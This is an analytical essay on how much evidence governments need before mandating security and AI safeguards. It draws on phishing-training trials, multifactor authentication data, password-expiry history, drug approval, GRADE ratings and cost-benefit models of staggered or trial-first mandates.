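Many companies send their employees simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method called embedded training. In IBM's 2023 survey of breached organizations, employee training had the second-strongest association with lower breach costs among 26 factors, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. In Marsh McLennan's data, organizations that ran phishing simulations at least once a year had a 43% lower risk of an event (a signal strength of 1.76). As with hardening, though, the few organizations that didn't may also have neglected many other security measures.

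An organization's own records can make phishing training look harmful or excellent. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Only people who clicked received the training, and they were more likely to click again anyway, which makes training seem to double the risk. The university could also have truthfully announced that 80% of the employees it trained passed the next test.

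Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on one email raised an employee's chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, after adjusting for employees' histories and stable differences between them. Everyone who clicked received the training, so isolating its effect would require a comparison group of people who click and get no training.

### Randomized trials of phishing training

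*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) included a control group that received no training. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the control group. The rates were about 4.6% of emails with training and 3.7% without.

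False reassurance may be part of the reason. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so this is only weak evidence.

In the same experiment, a short warning at the top of the simulated emails was a much better control. Employees who received the warnings took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in a group of similar size without them. The two-thirds reduction may not hold in ordinary use, because the company put the warnings only on simulated emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

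A trial at UC San Diego Health was slightly more favorable to training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees over eight months, using ten simulated phishing emails. About a fifth of the employees, chosen at random, saw only an error page if they clicked. The rest got one of four kinds of training. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjustment, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

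The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A company that tested employees first with the vacation email and later with the Outlook one could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received one but didn't complete it. Ho and colleagues suspect that the training caused some of this difference, because completing a non-interactive page was not associated with lower odds. But the trial randomized only who was offered training, and completing an interactive session required answering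 every question, so the employees who finished one may have been unusually careful.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) may explain how training that few people read can still help a little. The study sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Trained employees did better than untrained ones, but a message that only warned of consequences for failing again worked at least as well as training. The benefit apparently came from being reminded that phishing exists rather than from the lesson.

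The effect on clicks is too small to explain the 43% difference in the insurance data. If every incident began with phishing, and incidents fell in proportion to clicks, the San Diego result would imply a reduction of about 12%. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that phishing causes 16% of breaches, which would lower the implied reduction to about 2%. Even that may be too high, because attackers can email many people at once. If 50 employees independently decide whether to click on an email, the chance that at least one does is above 99% with or without training.

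Simulations might also help in ways that the San Diego trial didn't measure. Employees who get used to looking for phishing may report real attacks sooner, and the company can then warn others. In the 15-month experiment, about 10% of employees' reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. Still, differences between organizations are likelier to explain most of the 43%.

### The results side by side

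| Control | Study and method | Outcome | Unit studied | Effect | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multifactor authentication | Meyer and colleagues, account records | Estimated takeovers | Account | 99.2% lower risk | No adjustment for who used it; own product |
| Multifactor authentication | Doerfler and colleagues, records of known attacks | Attacker fails a phone prompt or text-message check | Login check | 96–99% of phishing and 76–90% of targeted attacks stopped | Only attacks Google knew about; own product |
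| Multifactor authentication | Marsh McLennan, questionnaires and claims | Event reported to an insurer | Organization | 31% lower risk | Organizational maturity and size |
| Phishing simulations | Marsh McLennan, questionnaires and claims | Event reported to an insurer | Organization | 43% lower risk | Organizational maturity and size |
| Employee training | IBM's 2023 survey | Cost of a breach | Breached organization | Second of 26 factors | Victims only; organizational maturity |
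| Phishing training | Hydari and colleagues, adjusted company records | Click on the next simulated email | Employee | 1.4 to 7.1 points higher after a click and training | Nobody clicked without getting training |
| Phishing training | Lain and colleagues, 15-month randomized experiment | Dangerous action after a simulated email | Employee | 27% more dangerous actions | Proxy outcome |
| Phishing training | Ho and colleagues, randomized trial | Click on a simulated email | Employee | 1.7 points lower | Proxy outcome |
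| Phishing training | Lain and colleagues, six-week randomized experiment | Response to simulated emails | Employee | No better than a reminder | Proxy outcome; short duration |

Which of the two controls looks better depends on whether the effect is measured for individual accounts and employees or for whole organizations. Multifactor authentication looks excellent for accounts, while phishing training does little for individual employees. For organizations, phishing training looks good and the benefit of multifactor authentication looks modest. A company that relied only on the insurance ranking would pay for phishing simulations before multifactor authentication, which is probably the wrong order.

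### Lessons for AI safeguards

Studies of an output filter could easily conflict in the same way. Suppose the filter stops 99% of harmful replies in a company's own chatbot, but 30% of the harmful replies its model produces reach people through other firms' apps, which don't use the filter. A test of the chatbot would show a 99% reduction, and a study of everyone who uses the model would show 69%. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would measure how much protection the public gets.

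To explain such a gap, researchers need to know which products the filter covers and how each harmful reply reached the user. Otherwise they can't tell a weak filter from a good one that covers too few products.

Evaluating staff training on AI requires similar care. Say a company wants employees to catch mistakes in AI-drafted documents. It could plant known errors in some drafts and randomly assign employees to a course, a one-line reminder or nothing. Comparing the course and reminder groups would show whether the course's content adds anything. Each group should get equally difficult errors, and the results should include people who never finish the course. If the company instead trained only employees who had missed an error, it would have the same problem as the university's phishing records. Catching planted errors is a proxy outcome, so the company should also track the real mistakes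 that reach its customers.

Agreement between studies is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Suppose a useless filter has a 40% chance of looking effective in a customer survey, because well-run companies buy it, and a 20% chance in a laboratory test, because the testers miss its flaws. If those errors are independent, both studies will be wrong 8% of the time. A second survey of similar customers would probably repeat the first one's error, so the chance that both are wrong would stay close to 40%. For the same reason, insurance claims sorted by how each attack began would add more to the case for multi-factor authentication than a third technology company's study of its own login checks.

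## The evidence standard for mandating a safeguard

A company that installs an ineffective filter wastes its own money and can remove the filter the next month. A government that requires the same filter extends the mistake to every company the law covers, and repealing the law can take years. The mandate also makes the filter harder to study, because researchers soon have no similar companies without it to use as a comparison. These are reasons for lawmakers to want better evidence than a voluntary buyer does, but current AI laws require little evidence that the safeguards they mandate prevent harm.

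### What AI laws ask for

| Law | Start | What a company has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Manage risks, test, document, keep logs and allow human oversight |
| EU AI Act, ban on AI that undresses people | December 2, 2026 | Have safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned images |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents |
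| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo a yearly independent audit |

These laws mostly require that a safeguard exists, that the company documents it, or that somebody audits it. None of them appears to require proof that the safeguard reduces harm to people.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, are the most detailed. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Article 9 requires companies to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit and does not specify who decides. Companies must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This is good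 practice, but they could satisfy the article by measuring a proxy outcome, such as the share of correct answers. The technical documents must show that a system complies with the Act's requirements, but they do not have to show that the requirements prevent harm.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page says human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks". The system's design must let its overseers understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override it and stop it. A company could provide all of this and still have overseers who miss most errors, as some experiments on human oversight suggest. However, Article 14 says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could ask for more than a stop button and a training record. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how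 to check this. A regulator might plant known errors in a system's output and count how many the overseers catch, with a comparison group to show what the oversight adds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, not because of new evidence about whether the safeguards work. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

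The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff in using AI. Companies now have to take measures to support "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The preamble cites data on the burden of the old duty but no evidence on whether training prevents harm. Phishing training has had poor results, so it is reasonable to doubt the benefit, but lawmakers can't tell from the burden alone whether a duty is worth keeping.

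The ban on AI that undresses people comes closest to requiring proof of effect. It applies to systems made for that purpose and to general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. A company therefore needs evidence about its system's output, but not about victims. If users move to another generator, the company will have complied while the number of victims stays the same.

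The American laws focus on the developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they use outsiders to assess whether those measures are effective. Effectiveness is only a topic the framework must cover, so a developer that honestly describes a weak method and follows it has met the requirement. New York's law also relies on published frameworks. The value of Illinois's audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Checking that a company followed its own framework is useful, but the safeguards in that framework may not work.

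Some of this caution is justified, because these state laws mainly address disasters that have never happened, and no developer could show that its safeguards have made them rarer. The justification is much weaker for common harms, such as bad advice or discrimination in hiring.

### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

#### Mandates and implementation

Woods and Seymour doubt that requiring specific controls will reduce risk, because so much depends on how firms implement them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the example of a law that orders firms to install every security update within a set number of days. Since attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, and severity scores don't reliably identify which, firms would waste much of their effort even if the law covered only severe flaws. Woods and Seymour prefer the US government's approach of funding a public catalogue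 of flaws, a center that coordinates repairs, and a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

The evidence for this alternative is no stronger than the evidence for mandates. The review suggests that the government's programs may help explain why fast updating goes along with fewer incidents, but it doesn't compare firms that use the programs with firms that don't. Lawmakers can also require a control to work to a set standard. The American emergency-braking rule specifies what a car must do at given speeds, so a badly implemented system doesn't comply. Rules like this may suit AI models better than company networks, because a few developers run the models that many millions of people use, and a regulator can test a handful of systems more easily than thousands. They would help less with safeguards that each customer sets up separately, such as human review.

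#### A high standard for committal policies

Another position is that lawmakers should adopt drastic policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued this in 2024 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which calls such policies "highly committal" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) adds that AI has no established process for reaching scientific agreement. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to create one modeled on the United Nations' climate panel, which uses standard terms for degrees of likelihood and records dissent.

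Such a process could help lawmakers distinguish a real scientific dispute from a lobbying campaign. But the climate panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, while a safeguard for one AI model can be out of date within months. A high standard for evidence of risk also leaves out whether the safeguard works and what it costs. Strong evidence that chatbots harm teenagers wouldn't show that age checks protect them, and even weak evidence of harm could justify a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

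#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for never acting. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests later used similar arguments about climate change. In AI, the companies that new rules would affect also conduct or fund much of the research, so waiting for better evidence can mean depending on those companies to produce it.

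Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that the rules would be a burden, but a lighter one than substantive regulation. They also argue that if the paperwork leads to stricter laws, as some fear, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers.

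Tobacco is a strong case for acting on evidence of danger, but it also shows why safeguards need their own evidence. Cigarette makers sold filtered and "light" cigarettes, which produced less tar when a machine smoked them. Smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply and covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that decades of such changes had brought no important reduction in disease. A government that had correctly recognized the danger of smoking and made light cigarettes compulsory in 1970 would still have mandated an ineffective safeguard.

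None of the 15 goals would require a developer to compare outcomes with and without a safeguard, so a country could meet all of them and still not know which safeguards work. One of the goals, labeling AI-generated content, is itself a safeguard, so its effect on harm also needs testing.

#### Predictions before harm occurs

The California Report takes a middle position because it accepts simulations and historical cases as evidence, and these can support a policy before anyone has observed the harm. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, while waiting may leave society unprepared. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines, and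 adopting policies that produce better evidence.

The nuclear prediction is reliable because it rests on thoroughly tested physics. There is no comparable theory of how AI models behave or how people misuse them. Historical cases are also easy to select to fit a conclusion. The California Report cites seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as examples of successful regulation, but someone arguing the opposite could cite compulsory password changes.

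### A mandate that outran its evidence

For decades, many organizations made employees change their passwords every 60 or 90 days, on the sensible theory that changing a stolen password locks the thief out. Auditors checked for the practice, and the payment card industry's security standard made it a condition of handling card data.

The benefit of forced password changes was always limited. If thefts occur at random times and everyone changes passwords every 90 days, a thief has an average of 45 days to use a stolen password, and most thieves need far less. People also choose new passwords that resemble their old ones. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 university accounts whose owners had been forced to change passwords regularly. Given an old password, the researchers' software could guess the next one within five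 attempts for 17% of accounts. With unlimited offline guesses, it found at least 41% of new passwords within seconds.

In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organizations to stop requiring routine password changes, but to still force a change when there was evidence that someone had stolen a password. Bill Burr, who had written influential NIST password guidance more than a decade earlier, told *The Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of it. The payment card industry's standard did not offer an alternative to 90-day password changes until 2022.

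Zhang and colleagues measured how easily passwords could be guessed, not how many accounts were broken into, so their study doesn't prove that forced changes were useless. More than half of the new passwords withstood even the stronger attack. But the changes certainly took time. In an organization with 10,000 employees, four changes a year at ten minutes each take about 6,700 hours. Nobody had shown that the changes prevented enough break-ins to justify that time, and testing the rule would have taken little effort. A large employer could have exempted a random half of its staff and compared account takeovers between the two groups.

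Mandates like this last partly because people fear being blamed for removing them. A security manager who drops the rule and then suffers a break-in looks negligent, while nobody notices the hours employees waste following it. The same could happen with AI. If a law required chatbots to show a break reminder every 30 minutes, few politicians would want to repeal the law, even if every teenager had learned to dismiss the reminder without reading it.

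### How medicine sets its standards

#### Drug approval

Since 1938, companies have had to show American regulators that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress also required "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally looked for two convincing trials, though it often accepted one with other supporting evidence.

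Medicine came to require trials partly because plausible treatments kept failing in them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with them were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomized trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. An AI filter that improved a proxy outcome could likewise do harm, for example by sending distressed users to a worse chatbot.

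Applying the drug standard to AI safeguards raises two difficulties with opposite implications. First, approval only permits doctors to prescribe a drug, whereas a mandate compels companies to use a safeguard even if they think it doesn't suit them, which is an argument for requiring even stronger evidence for a mandate. Second, drug law places the burden of proof on the seller of a new and possibly dangerous product. In AI, that product is the model, so a strict analogy would require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, rather than require a government to prove that a safeguard works before mandating it.

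Drug trials also suit a product that stays the same, like a pill, but a developer may change both a model and its filter several times during a trial.

#### GRADE

Many medical organizations, including the World Health Organization, use a more flexible system called GRADE to rate evidence. Bommasani mentions it as an example of the established processes other fields use to decide which evidence is credible.

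GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: a high risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (the wrong people, treatment or outcome), imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden a benefit.

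Here is a rough application to some of the controls covered earlier. Trained reviewers might well differ by a level.

| Control and outcome | Starting level | Adjustment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-factor authentication, account takeovers | Low (observational) | Up for a very large effect | Moderate or high |
| AI Consult, patients' treatment failures | High (randomized) | Down for imprecision | Moderate |
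| Age prompt in *SAFE-Teen*, harm to teenagers | High (controlled experiment) | Down twice, for simulated users and a proxy outcome | Low |
| AI access controls in IBM's survey, breaches | Low (observational) | Down for risk of bias | Very low |

The ratings describe confidence in an estimate, not how good the control is. Reviewers would have moderate confidence that AI Consult's effect lies somewhere between a useful benefit and slight harm. The rating can also change depending on which outcome is measured. If the question were only whether the age prompt improves chatbots' replies in a test, the evidence from *SAFE-Teen* would rate much higher.

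GRADE usefully separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel also considers side effects, costs and what patients value. It can strongly recommend a treatment on low-quality evidence when the danger is life-threatening and the treatment has little downside, and only weakly recommend one on high-quality evidence when benefits and drawbacks are close. Lawmakers could do the same by publishing a rating of the evidence alongside their reasons for acting on it, so that a later government would know which mandates rested on weak evidence.

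### Mandate now or wait for a trial

Suppose a harm costs society $100 million a year. A control costs $8 million a year and has a 50% chance of reducing the harm by 30%. Otherwise it does nothing.

If the government mandates the control now, the average yearly benefit is:

0.5 × $30 million − $8 million = $7 million

Alternatively, it could wait a year for a trial that settles the question. It gains nothing in that year. Afterwards it mandates the control only if it works, so it never pays for a useless one:

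0.5 × ($30 million − $8 million) = $11 million a year

Waiting for the trial's result costs $7 million in the first year and gains an extra $4 million in each later year, so it pays if the result stays useful for more than 7 / 4 = 1.75 years after the first. Over five years, mandating now is worth $35 million and waiting is worth $44 million. If the developer replaces the model after two years and the result no longer applies, mandating now is worth $14 million and waiting is worth $11 million.

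The result depends heavily on how likely the control is to work:

| Chance that the control works | Yearly benefit of mandating now | Yearly benefit after a trial | How long the answer must stay useful for waiting to beat mandating now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −$5 million | $2.2 million | Any length of time |
| 50% | $7 million | $11 million | 1.75 further years |
| 90% | $19 million | $19.8 million | About 24 further years |

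A trial is most valuable when the government is unsure whether the control works. If the government is already 90% confident that it does, a trial would nearly always confirm what everyone expected, and a year without the control would cost $19 million.

Real trials are also less decisive than this one. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The yearly benefit after the trial then falls from $11 million to $8.7 million, and the answer has to stay useful for about four further years instead of 1.75, which is a long time for a finding about an AI product.

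#### Starting with half

The government could require a random half of companies to adopt the control in the first year and compare the two groups. It would gain half of $7 million that year and, if the comparison is as conclusive as the trial, $11 million in each later year. The five-year total would be $47.5 million, more than if it had required the control at every company or at none in the first year.

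The government could also start with 90% of companies and hold back the rest, which would raise the five-year total to $50.3 million. But a 90–10 split needs about 2.8 times as many companies as an even split to give an equally precise answer. With fewer companies than that, the government would earn more in the first year but have a less precise answer to guide its decisions in later years.

#### Costs that nobody can recover

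In these examples, a government that drops a useless control stops paying for it. Many controls also cost money to install, and dropping them doesn't recover that money. If installation costs $40 million, mandating the control for everyone now loses an average of $5 million over five years. Waiting for the trial gains $24 million, because companies install the control only if it works. Starting with half gains $17.5 million, so a smaller first group would be better. A government should be willing to pay more for evidence first when a mandate would cost more to undo.

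#### When no trial is possible

A disaster that would cost $100 billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, also has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If a control has a 50% chance of reducing that risk by 30%, mandating it is again worth $7 million a year on average. But a one-year trial could not show whether the control worked, because the disaster would probably not happen either way. Waiting for a trial would therefore lose that expected benefit without answering the question. A government that insists on outcome data in such a case has decided against the mandate, even if it claims to be undecided. Safety cases and attacks by hired testers could still help it revise the 50% estimate, but would not settle whether the control works.

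### Matching the proof to the mandate

One way to handle such different cases is a graded standard, under which the proof required rises with the cost and irreversibility of the mandate and falls with the severity of the harm. The arithmetic supports this. Leaving installation costs aside, a mandate breaks even when the chance that the control works is:

p = C / (r × H)

C is the yearly cost of the control, r is the share of harm it would prevent if it works, and H is the yearly harm. In the example, p is 8 / 30, or about 27%. Tripling C alone raises p to 80%, and multiplying H alone by ten lowers p to 2.7%.

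In practice, a graded standard might look like this:

| Type of mandate | Example | Evidence needed to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to record or report | Logging which safeguards were on during an incident | A clear account of who will use the data, and for what |
| Cheap and easy to reverse, severe harm | A filter on requests for help with biological weapons | Laboratory tests, including wrongful refusals, and an independent attempt to defeat it |
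| Cheap and easy to reverse, moderate harm | Break reminders for teenagers | A randomized or staggered trial, with a proxy outcome if necessary |
| Expensive or hard to reverse | Identity checks for every chatbot user | Evidence of less harm from at least two methods with different weaknesses, and a study of side effects and displacement |

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes how severe risks trigger stricter controls under the Act. Stricter controls usually cost more, so a government may need better evidence that they work before imposing them, even though the severity of the harm is a reason to accept weaker evidence.

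That tension is a serious weakness of the graded standard. An order to halt the training of a powerful model would be very expensive, which raises the level of proof required, but it would aim to prevent an extremely severe harm, which lowers it. There is no way to decide which should prevail without numbers, and even then the answer may depend almost entirely on an estimate of H that nobody can check. Anyone who wants a mandate could lower the standard by describing a bigger catastrophe. A government could limit this by asking for evidence that the harm is plausible, separately from its size, and by publishing the range of expert estimates instead of the highest one.

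One alternative is a fixed high standard, which is easier to apply consistently than a graded one and harder to manipulate, but rules out almost every safeguard against rare disasters. Casper and colleagues would begin with process rules and postpone many of the harder choices. Liability would let companies choose their own safeguards and make them pay when they choose badly, though it works poorly if a disaster would bankrupt the company. The graded standard seems preferable for the large middle group of safeguards that cost something, probably help and could be tested in a trial within a year or two.

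### Staggered starts, expiry dates and data duties

A government will sometimes mandate safeguards on weak evidence, whatever standard it chooses. The design of the law then determines whether anyone finds out if the safeguards work.

#### Who goes first

A staggered start helps show a rule's effect only if the order in which companies become subject to it has little to do with their risks. The AI Act's two starting dates don't meet that condition, because one applies to uses such as hiring and the other to products such as medical devices. A comparison of the two groups in early 2028 would reflect these differences more than the Act's effect.

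Under the European Union's amendments to the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Comparing these systems with regulated ones would not reliably show whether the rules work, because companies choose when to launch and redesign. A company with a weak system has a good reason to launch it early and leave it alone, so the exempt systems could do worse even if the rules had no effect.

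A lottery avoids this problem and can be a fair way to decide who must comply first, but it needs enough participants. If a law covers only six developers and chance assigns three to start early, there are 20 possible ways to divide them. Even if all three early starters did better than all three others, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance 10% of the time. Such a law would instead have to require each developer to give the safeguard to a random share of its users.

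Some safeguards shouldn't have a staggered start. If a developer blocked requests for help with weapons on 90% of its accounts, a determined attacker would look for one of the other 10%. A staggered start suits safeguards against accidents and bad advice, because the people without protection aren't trying to exploit the gap.

The AI Act allows testing in real conditions before a system goes on the market, and the European Union has extended such testing to more types of product. Companies could use these tests to compare two forms of human oversight before the oversight duty begins, and regulators could encourage them to publish the results.

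#### Reviews and expiry dates

A review date requires a government to reconsider a rule, while an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it. In a 2026 document, the Council of the EU calls the AI Act "flexible and future-proof" and describes continuous monitoring and revision. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It must also report more broadly on the need for amendments by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that.

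The first of these reports will come eight months after the high-risk rules begin for sensitive uses, and no later than the day they begin for regulated products, so it can include little evidence about the rules' effects. A better date would be one or two years after companies have to comply, with the outcome measures chosen before the rules start.

Reviews can also fail to change anything for years. In 2011 the FDA gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, based on a proxy outcome, and required a further trial. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the result, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. If the approval had expired automatically, the manufacturer would have had to justify keeping the drug on the market, rather than the FDA having to justify withdrawing it.

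But an effective safeguard could also expire because nobody paid for a study or because a legislature was busy. Companies that dislike a mandate would have an incentive to withhold the data that could save it. And if lawmakers renewed only safeguards with a statistically significant benefit, one in five effective safeguards would lapse even if each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Almost all effective safeguards against rare harms would lapse, because trials would rarely detect their benefit.

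The default should therefore depend on the type of mandate. An expensive rule against a common harm could expire unless the evidence supports it, since that evidence should exist after a few years, while a cheap rule against a catastrophe could continue unless there is good reason to think it useless. In either case, a company shouldn't benefit from failing to supply the required data, so the law could extend the mandate for that company until it supplies them.

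#### What companies should have to record

Woods and Seymour believe that if governments make the right data public, researchers will do the studies. Laws that force companies to disclose data breaches produced the records used in many academic studies, and national surveys made others possible in Israel, Italy and the Netherlands. But breach records list only victims, so a requirement to report data on AI safeguards should also cover systems that never had an incident.

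Like insurers, a regulator would need to know which safeguards were on and how much people used each system. Companies should also have to report the outcomes the regulator named in advance, how they detected them, and the results of every test of a safeguard, including those that found no benefit.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and companies to monitor those systems after release, which could supply part of the evidence. However, the European Union removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This gives companies more freedom to fit monitoring to their own systems, but if each company counts errors differently, nobody will be able to combine the results.

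A legal duty could also make companies less reluctant to write down anything a court might later use against them. Casper and colleagues argue that when every developer has to document risks, no developer gains an advantage by staying silent. They propose letting courts compare a defendant's records with its competitors' and giving regulators the full documents while the public sees redacted versions. These measures could encourage careful work, but they could also lead companies to write documents mainly for the courtroom, so regulators would still need to inspect some systems themselves.

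Collecting more data also carries risks. Records of teenagers' conversations about suicide are among the most sensitive a company can hold, and a breach could do more harm than the safeguard prevents. Often a regulator needs only counts for people with and without the safeguard, and a small sample of records that approved reviewers can read. A duty to collect data should meet the same test as any other mandate, and should end if nobody uses the records to keep, change or drop a safeguard within a few years.
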